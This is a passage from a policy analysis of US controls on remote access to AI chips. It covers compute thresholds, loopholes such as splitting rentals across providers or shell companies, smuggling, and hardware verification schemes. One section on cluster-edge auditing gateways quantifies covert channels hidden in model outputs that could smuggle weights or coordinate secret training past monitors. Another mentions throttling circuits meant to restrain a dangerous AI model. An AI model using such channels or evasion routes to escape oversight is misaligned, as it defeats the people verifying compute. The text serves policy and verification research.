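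| Chip | TPP | Chips within 12 million TPP | Combined 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 750 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 750 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | 500 |

A GB300 rack holds 72 chips, so the third rack crosses the threshold. The combined speed in the last row is a third lower because TPP uses whichever bit length gives the highest score. For the GB300 that is 4 bits, which developers use mainly to run models. The chip is slower relative to its TPP at the 8 and 16 bits more common in training, so the threshold is stricter for the newest chips than for the H100.

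It is unclear whether a single rack of Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, crosses the threshold. Nvidia advertises 35 petaflops per chip for 4-bit training and 50 for 4-bit inference. A rack of 72 chips comes to 10.1 million TPP using the training figure and 14.4 million using the inference figure.

All this is far below the size of a leading company's cluster. Meta used 16,000 H100s, or about 253 million TPP, to train Llama 3.1 405B, and 757 H100s would need four years for the same run. At DeepSeek's efficiency, however, 757 H100s could do the computation for DeepSeek-V3 in five months. That is also about three times the 256-chip group that BIS considered exempting in 2023.

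TPP measures speed, and the rule does not limit how long a customer may use the chips. A company that rents 757 H100s for a year gets more computing than one that rents 5,000 for a month, but only the second crosses the threshold. The rule slows a training run but does not limit its size. The delay can still be serious for a company trying to keep up with competitors that release a new model every few months.

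Whether a chip counts toward the limit also depends on its own classification. According to Morrison Foerster's list of covered items, supplying a foreign data center with H20s would not need a license under this section, because the H20 is not in 3A090. But 5,100 H20s have a combined TPP of more than 12 million. A buyer with enough money and electricity can thus avoid the aggregate limit by using chips that the single-chip thresholds don't cover.

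### One site

Suppose a Japanese data center has 5,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a Chinese company. The rented chips total 11.1 million TPP, so the data center needs no license. If the company rents another 100, the total rises to 12.7 million and the data center needs one. The 4,200 chips that serve other customers do not count toward the total.

It is less clear whether the data center needs a license to rent 400 chips each to two unrelated Chinese companies. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another. Neither rental needs a license if the threshold applies to each customer separately, but both do if it applies to all such customers together. A cautious operator would follow the second reading, which better fits the section's purpose of controlling data centers that supply large amounts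 of computing to companies from these countries.

### Two sites joined by a network

Suppose the same operator splits 1,200 H100s for one Chinese customer evenly between two cities. Each site provides 9.5 million TPP, for a total of 19 million. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers." According to Morrison Foerster, a digital network connection is enough to link sites if it lets them pool their resources, spread work among themselves and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate as one.

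This is a clear improvement on the 2022 definition, which depended on physical volume. Two buildings can be linked whether they are next to each other or on different continents. Lagonsin describes an American service that presents two data centers to customers as one logical cluster. A similar service that operated abroad and served Chinese companies would be easy to classify.

The definition also sets no minimum speed, which matters because low-communication training needs little bandwidth. If the two sites each trained a copy of a 70-billion-parameter model and exchanged 4-bit updates every 100 steps, they would need an average of about 0.8 gigabits per second between them, which an ordinary business connection can carry. A rule that counted only sites with fast links would not cover such a run.

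It is uncertain whether this definition covers training a model across several sites. The sites would exchange model updates and work toward the same result, so they arguably share resources. But they would not necessarily balance workloads or replicate data in the usual sense, and if the definition requires all three elements, the operator could argue that the sites are separate. The definition fits a company that runs a chatbot from several data centers much better, because such a company normally keeps copies of its model and data at each one and sends every request to a site with free capacity. The control may therefore apply more clearly to chips that only run advanced models than to chips that train them, even though BIS justifies it mainly by the training.

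Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest, and to comment on how BIS adds up sites. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

### One customer, several providers

A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of four unrelated providers. Each provider would supply only 11.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but the company would have 2,800 chips and 44 million TPP, nearly four times the threshold. It could repeat the DeepSeek-V3 run in about six weeks.

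If the company connects the four sites for a training run, they might meet the definition of linked data centers. But the link would exist only in the company's software. Each provider would see encrypted traffic going to an outside address, as it does with most customers. It would have no reason to know about the other three sites, and the chip supplier would know even less.

Section 744.24 applies when someone has "knowledge," which in US export rules includes being aware that something is highly probable and deliberately avoiding the facts. A provider that saw its customer's plans for a four-site cluster could not ignore them, but one that had only rented out 700 chips probably would not be violating anything.

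To count this case reliably, BIS would have to add up each customer's computing power across providers. Providers would need to report their rentals to BIS or to each other, including rentals below 12 million TPP, because those make up the hidden total. Many foreign providers would resist giving customer lists to a US agency. Without such reports, the customer may be the only party that knows how much it has rented.

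### Who the customer is

Even at one site, the accuracy of a compute count depends on how well the provider knows its customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centers, chip factories and exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership and control. Customers can also get access indirectly, so a Chinese company that rents through a reseller in Singapore should still be counted.

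Shell companies can make it hard to establish the nationality of a customer's parent company. If ten companies registered in Singapore each rent 700 chips at one site, the site provides 111 million TPP. A provider that knows they all belong to a group in China needs a license. If the ownership records lead only to a nominee director and a mailing address, the provider may count them all as Singaporean and record a total of zero for Chinese customers. In this example, the shells help the group avoid the license requirement by hiding its nationality, not by splitting the rental into smaller pieces.

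The authorities have trouble with this even when investigating a single company. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to ABC News, and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later, and US and Singaporean officials inspected its sites. The Justice Department's criminal investigation was still under way in November 2026. Singapore has separately confirmed investigating possible false declarations about servers shipped through its territory to Malaysia.

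Megaspeed may not be the only intermediary. In an interview with Leong (2026), *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, The Information journalist Jing Yang points to a $7.5 billion gap in the chip figures that suggests there are others.

### Reactions in the first weeks

Before the rule took effect, Nvidia told customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026). Nvidia has since told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have put related loans on hold, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of findings by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or canceled.

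At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, renting 757 H100s costs about $13 million a year. If the affected contracts ran for four years each, their total value would be enough to rent well over 200 times that many chips for the same period. This suggests that many of these customers were renting far more than the threshold, although some of the delays may come from the new license requirement for the five countries.

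Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis (2026) say in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that they believe in some restrictions, but warn that "poorly shaped ones are damaging to US interests." They wrote this a few days before BIS issued the rule, when they expected Congress to act instead.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The bureau has decades of experience with terms such as "knowledge" and "transfer," so the rule may be unclear on points like the two-customer case partly because the bureau did not draft it.

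Congress had been working on the gap for longer. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power to regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republicans and two Democrats as backers of the Senate version, which has not passed.

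The bill would add to the powers BIS has under the November rule. BIS can use section 744.24 only where someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip abroad, and it describes the section as a control on overseas data centers. A Chinese company that rents H100s in Virginia appears to be outside it, because the chips never leave the United States. The bill would let BIS regulate that rental directly. It would also remove doubts about whether BIS can regulate foreign data center operators that already have all the chips they need and do not fear losing future supplies.

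### Chips that nobody counts

An aggregate limit covers only computing power that passes through someone who has to obey it. Patel and colleagues estimate, from their firm's commercial model of chip production and sales, that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and cooling, that would be roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. Outsiders cannot check the model, but if the true figure is at least half the estimate, smuggled chips give China computing power comparable to a large share of Huawei's output in 2026.

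Smuggled chips already needed a license, so a new license requirement does not directly affect them. The November rule may even add to the supply. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of Nvidia B300s came up for resale within ten days. The trader GPU Mart attributed a surge in sales to the rule, and a vendor in Shenzhen told the *South China Morning Post* that his customers included Russians and Iranians.

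If an operator sells chips that it can no longer rent to Chinese customers, those chips can end up in China permanently. While they were in a Malaysian data center, the operator knew where they were and could cut off a customer's access. This is the best argument for licensing rentals instead of banning them, and it may be why BIS chose to review applications case by case. The strength of this argument depends on how many of the B300s reach China, which early reports of sales offers do not show.

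Defenders of the rule can point to the shortage in China. According to Yang, DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, now have more money than computing power to spend it on. Such companies gain a lot from every foreign data center they can rent. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that suppliers and investors are pulling back from anything related to China. Smuggling on the scale the three estimate has evidently not met the demand.

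SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to respond by moving training to China and running their models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. A company can spread copies of a finished model over many small, unconnected sites, each with less than 12 million TPP. It could assign each group of users to a fixed site, but it would have to avoid sending each request to the least busy site, since sharing the load that way could make the sites count as linked data centers.

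A training cluster inside China is much harder for BIS to limit. Its operator has no reason to apply for a US license for Huawei chips, and the US can't inspect the building. Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix system has a combined TPP of about 4.6 million, so three of them exceed the threshold above which a data center in Japan would need a license.

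## Licenses, location checks and records of use attached to chips

The license requirement on a chip's original sale no longer restricts the chip once it has been smuggled. Several proposals would attach the control to the chip itself, making it need regular permission to run, reveal its location, or record its use. Most of these mechanisms work the same way whether the owner runs chips separately or connects thousands of them, so regulators would not have to define a cluster, but most of the mechanisms also could not detect one.

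### Permits that run out

In January 2024 Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed offline licensing alongside the fixed set. A chip would run at full speed only while it held a signed permit, which the owner would have to keep renewing. The chip would not need an internet connection, because the owner could obtain the permit on another computer and transfer it on a memory stick.

The small permission-checking circuits that James Petrie designed could enforce such permits. Based on the parts that Ansari describes, a renewal would work roughly as follows. A circuit generates a random number from electrical noise. The owner sends the number to the license issuer, which signs it together with an allowance of computation. The circuit checks the signature using a public key that the manufacturer fixed in the silicon, then adds the allowance to its balance. The balance falls as the chip works, and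 when it reaches zero, the circuit blocks its part of the logic. Each permit includes a new random number, so the owner can't reuse the permit or copy it to another chip.

Permits that each allow a fixed number of operations would limit the total amount of computing, which the November 2026 rule does not do. If each permit covered 10²¹ operations, about what an H100 performs in a month at 40 percent of its peak, training Llama 3.1 405B would take about 38,000 permits. That would be true whether Meta used 19,000 chips for two months or 3,200 for a year, and however it connected them.

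The issuer would still have to add up the permits. It cannot determine from one chip whether that chip's month of work was part of one large training run or a thousand small jobs, and a buyer could spread its applications over shell companies. Permits are more useful against smuggling, because a smuggled chip stops working when its allowance runs out unless a front company keeps applying for new permits for it. An issuer could make that harder by asking for proof of the chip's location.

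Ansari finds no working prototype of an on-chip meter and gives the idea the second-lowest of four ratings, "requires R&D." Petrie's circuits cannot be added to chips already sold. The H100 has counters for arithmetic, memory access and NVLink traffic, and new firmware could perhaps use them to enforce an allowance. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined owner, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and firmware can access them. The owner could also refuse to install the new firmware.

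### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A regulator could slow a chip, rather than shut it down, when its permit expires or it fails a location check. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated circuits that slow a chip by restricting its access to data. The circuits are meant to restrain an AI model that may be acting dangerously, but a regulator could also use them to enforce permits and location checks.

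The researchers modeled an A100 in software and used it to simulate the main calculations involved in running models such as DeepSeek-V3. Some of the largest effects came from changing the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed prompt reading by up to 80 percent but had almost no effect on text generation. Making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced the speed of text generation by 80 percent and barely affected prompt reading. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or about 60 microseconds on an A100. The extra circuits would take up a negligible part of the chip.

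These results come from simulations of chips running models, not training them. In training, as in prompt reading, the chip does a lot of arithmetic with each number it fetches from memory, so a smaller cache would probably slow training too.

Mistakes do less harm under throttling than under a shutdown. A hospital that renewed its permit late would have a slow system for a while instead of none. But a chip throttled to a fifth of its speed is still worth something to a smuggler, who could connect five of them to replace one. Existing chips lack the new circuits, but signed firmware could throttle them more crudely by lowering their clock speed.

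### Measuring distance by time

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the server measures the total time *t*. The chip's distance *d* from the server can then be at most

d = c × t / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond.

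For example, a chip in Kuala Lumpur might respond to a server in Singapore, about 300 kilometers away, in 5 milliseconds, which would show that the chip is within 750 kilometers of the server. A chip on China's Hainan island, about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 13 milliseconds to respond. In practice it would take longer, because light travels a third slower in fiber and cables rarely run straight.

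An owner can delay an answer but cannot speed one up, so a fast answer shows that the chip is near the server. A slow answer may only mean that the network is busy, so the server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result. The method is less useful close to a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from China, so to rule out China, even a server in the same building as the chip would need an answer in under a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign.

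The test locates the key. If a smuggler can extract the key from a chip, a small computer in Kuala Lumpur can answer in the chip's place, so the check is only as reliable as the chip's tamper resistance.

A location check does not detect changes in domain size. An operator in Kuala Lumpur could join 5,000 chips into one cluster, rent it to a Chinese company and still pass every check. Remote-access licensing is meant to prevent this.

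### Nvidia's location software

Location verification is the most mature of these mechanisms, because Nvidia already offers a version of it. The company first presented the software as an option for customers (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*). In May 2026 Nvidia made it generally available as Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service (Converge Digest, *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, 2026). A small program on each server sends data on the chips' power use, temperature, performance and configuration to a service that Nvidia runs.

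On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes the requirement as part of a wider compliance program. The software verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by BIS, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

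The system covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is less than 2 percent of the chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026, although the new requirement should raise the number. The software can run on chips already in use, but its cryptographic check of a chip's integrity works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to daily.dev's *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*. Reports from an H100 are therefore less trustworthy, because the software can't check that chip's integrity in this way.

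A smuggler will not install the program, so its value comes from the records of honest operators. If one of their chips stops reporting, Nvidia has a reason to ask where it went. The configuration data might also show that an owner has regrouped its chips, but Nvidia has presented the program as a check on smuggling, not on cluster size.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering a bill, the Chip Security Act, that would make some form of tracking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

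The bill is now part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to its inclusion on December 3. The text came out on December 8 and contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days.

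The version that Huizenga offered for the defense bill in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country of listed AI chips and computers. The December text may differ. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether anyone had illegally diverted the product to a country such as China. It could be a periodic inspection, a statement from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, a timed location check, or another method that the department accepts. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

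The requirement applies to exports and transfers, so it would probably not cover a chip that stays with its current foreign owner, but it would cover a resale. The department could also check the location of chips that have already left the United States and keep a record of each product's location and current user. The text does not mention how the chips are connected, and it excludes network switch chips, so an owner could enlarge a high-bandwidth domain without affecting compliance.

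The amendment says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, a geographic lock, or physical changes to the chip for location checks. This is weaker than a ban on such requirements, because the same passage preserves the department's other enforcement powers. But companies can comply with software, audits or statements, and the Act by itself would not bring about offline licensing or throttling.

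If the law keeps the June deadlines and takes effect at the end of 2026, the department would propose rules by late September 2027 and finish them by the end of that year. It would assess stronger mechanisms by the end of 2028 and could require them up to two years later. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert who read the March version, calls these periods far too long. It also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random. An owner who knows the date can borrow chips for the day or hide things from inspectors, which is why nuclear inspectors can come at short notice.

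### Records of how many chips took part

A regulator needs records of use to learn how many chips worked on a job. Cloud companies already keep such records for billing, including the type of chip, the hours used, the network layout, the power drawn and the data sent. Ansari rates these records "currently deployable," and they work for chips already sold. The network layout can also show a change in domain size, if the company keeps its records honestly. The records do not cover chips that a company runs for itself or rents elsewhere.

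Software can also infer what customers are doing without reading their code. Classifiers that use signals such as power use and network traffic recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. But researchers have not systematically tested them against customers who disguise their training, and accuracy falls when a customer spreads a training run over several providers.

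US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required reports from cloud companies hosting clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second (about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits) and had networks faster than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Google's training run across four regions used much slower links, so a test based on fast networking would miss a cluster spread across distant sites.

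Signed records from the chips themselves would be harder to falsify. Each chip would report how many operations it had performed and how much data it had sent, and an auditor would compare the totals with what the owner had declared. The H100's counters record how much traffic crosses its links but not which chips receive it. For the auditor to establish the size of a domain, chips would also have to log which other chips they exchanged data with. Even then, two groups of chips that exchanged compressed updates over the internet could appear as two separate jobs.

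A programmable secure processor could combine several of these functions. In the sealed design by Petrie and colleagues, a second processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and monitors every instruction and all data going in or out. A regulator could give this processor signed rules to count operations, answer location checks, slow the chip when a permit expires and refuse connections to unapproved partners. If the owner enlarged the domain, the processor could block the extra connections, which neither a permit nor a location check can do. The regulator could also change the rules without replacing the chip.

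Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source processor designs, which buyers could inspect. Ansari points out that a single processor is also a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. That gap is serious because each chip in a current Nvidia rack can exchange more than a terabyte per second with its neighbors. A workshop could in principle take chips that have already been sold and seal them in such enclosures, but only one server at a time.

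### Recording the traffic at the edge of a cluster

Verification can also take place outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway for a treaty that would require data center owners to prove they run no undeclared work. The gateway lets traffic through and makes it possible to check that traffic later, whereas the inspected pods that Scher and Thiergart proposed limit traffic.

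All traffic between the AI chips and the outside passes through the gateway. For each batch of data, the gateway calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes, and sends it to the auditor, while the owner keeps the data. The auditor can later pick a fingerprint and demand the matching data, which goes to a separate, secure cluster. That cluster repeats the calculation to check whether the declared model produced the recorded output. The owner cannot substitute other data because the fingerprint would not match, and the auditor never reads the data directly.

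Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive splitter copies the light on the auditor's line, so the owner can confirm that only fingerprints leave. The gateway overwrites parts of each packet where the owner could hide a message, and sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no information. The overwriting requires random numbers, which the gateway produces by combining a number from each side. Each side commits to its number before seeing the other's.

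Messages hidden in the model's replies are harder to remove. Because of rounding differences, repeating a calculation does not always produce exactly the same text, and an owner could use this leeway to encode about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 chips each generated 2,000 tokens per second, the hidden channel would carry 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures would carry only about one kilobit per day.

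At 40 megabits per second, one of Covenant-72B's compressed updates of about 2 GB would take less than seven minutes to send, and the groups in that run exchanged updates only every 20 minutes or so. Two very large data centers could therefore, in theory, secretly train a model together using their replies to users as the channel. The 40-megabit estimate assumes that every chip is answering users, so each chip the owner diverts to secret training reduces the channel's capacity. Cankaya and colleagues expect software that gives exactly repeatable results to reduce that capacity further.

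The gateway would record traffic between two data centers that were training together, but it would not detect a change from domains of 8 chips to domains of 72, because that traffic never leaves the building. An owner could still run undeclared work inside the cluster, but could not get the results out unnoticed. The gateway depends on inspectors to rule out other connections, such as radio or signals over the power line, and it cannot find a data center that nobody has declared.

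Since the design leaves the chips unchanged, it could cover those already installed, including Huawei's, which American firmware can't reach. So far it has only been simulated. The simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built packet-rewriting devices that run at that faster speed. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

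### Objections from industry and from China

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's main trade group, called the Chip Security Act's on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). Nvidia is a member. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, and Foster has nothing in writing. Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds is better evidence because it shows that software location checks are practical at some scale, though not that they would withstand an owner trying to deceive them.

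The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that a location feature could give attackers a way into the systems that depend on the chips. The risk depends on the mechanism. A chip that signs a random number reveals almost nothing about its work, while Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including power and performance data from which an outsider could estimate how heavily a customer uses its chips. Nvidia has published the code of the program that runs on the server, so customers can at least check what it sends.

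A system that can stop chips is more dangerous than one that locates them. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against all kill switches and backdoors, saying that hackers and hostile governments would find and use them. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US promoted in the 1990s. Researchers found flaws in it. Reber accepted optional monitoring software that the customer controls. His argument applies fully to a remote command that disables chips. Offline licensing avoids that command, because nobody can send one to a chip that has no connection. But someone who stole the issuer's signing key could keep smuggled chips running, and if the issuer stopped issuing licenses for a few weeks, honest customers' chips could stop working.

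Foreign buyers also have to consider that Washington could use permit renewals as leverage in a trade dispute, long after they have paid for the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, says location checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. It also argues that the checks would let BIS approve more exports, because the bureau would no longer have to choose between broad restrictions and large-scale smuggling. These arguments are a reasonable defense of location checks, but not of expiring permits, which would leave a buyer dependent on American approval for as long as it used the chips.

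In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoor. The episode supports the industry's warning about lost trust, since the proposal of tracking was enough to raise suspicion. However, Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, so its reaction is weak evidence of how a buyer in Malaysia or Brazil would respond. Such a buyer may prefer a chip with a location check to waiting for a license, particularly if the check is open to inspection and cannot switch anything off.
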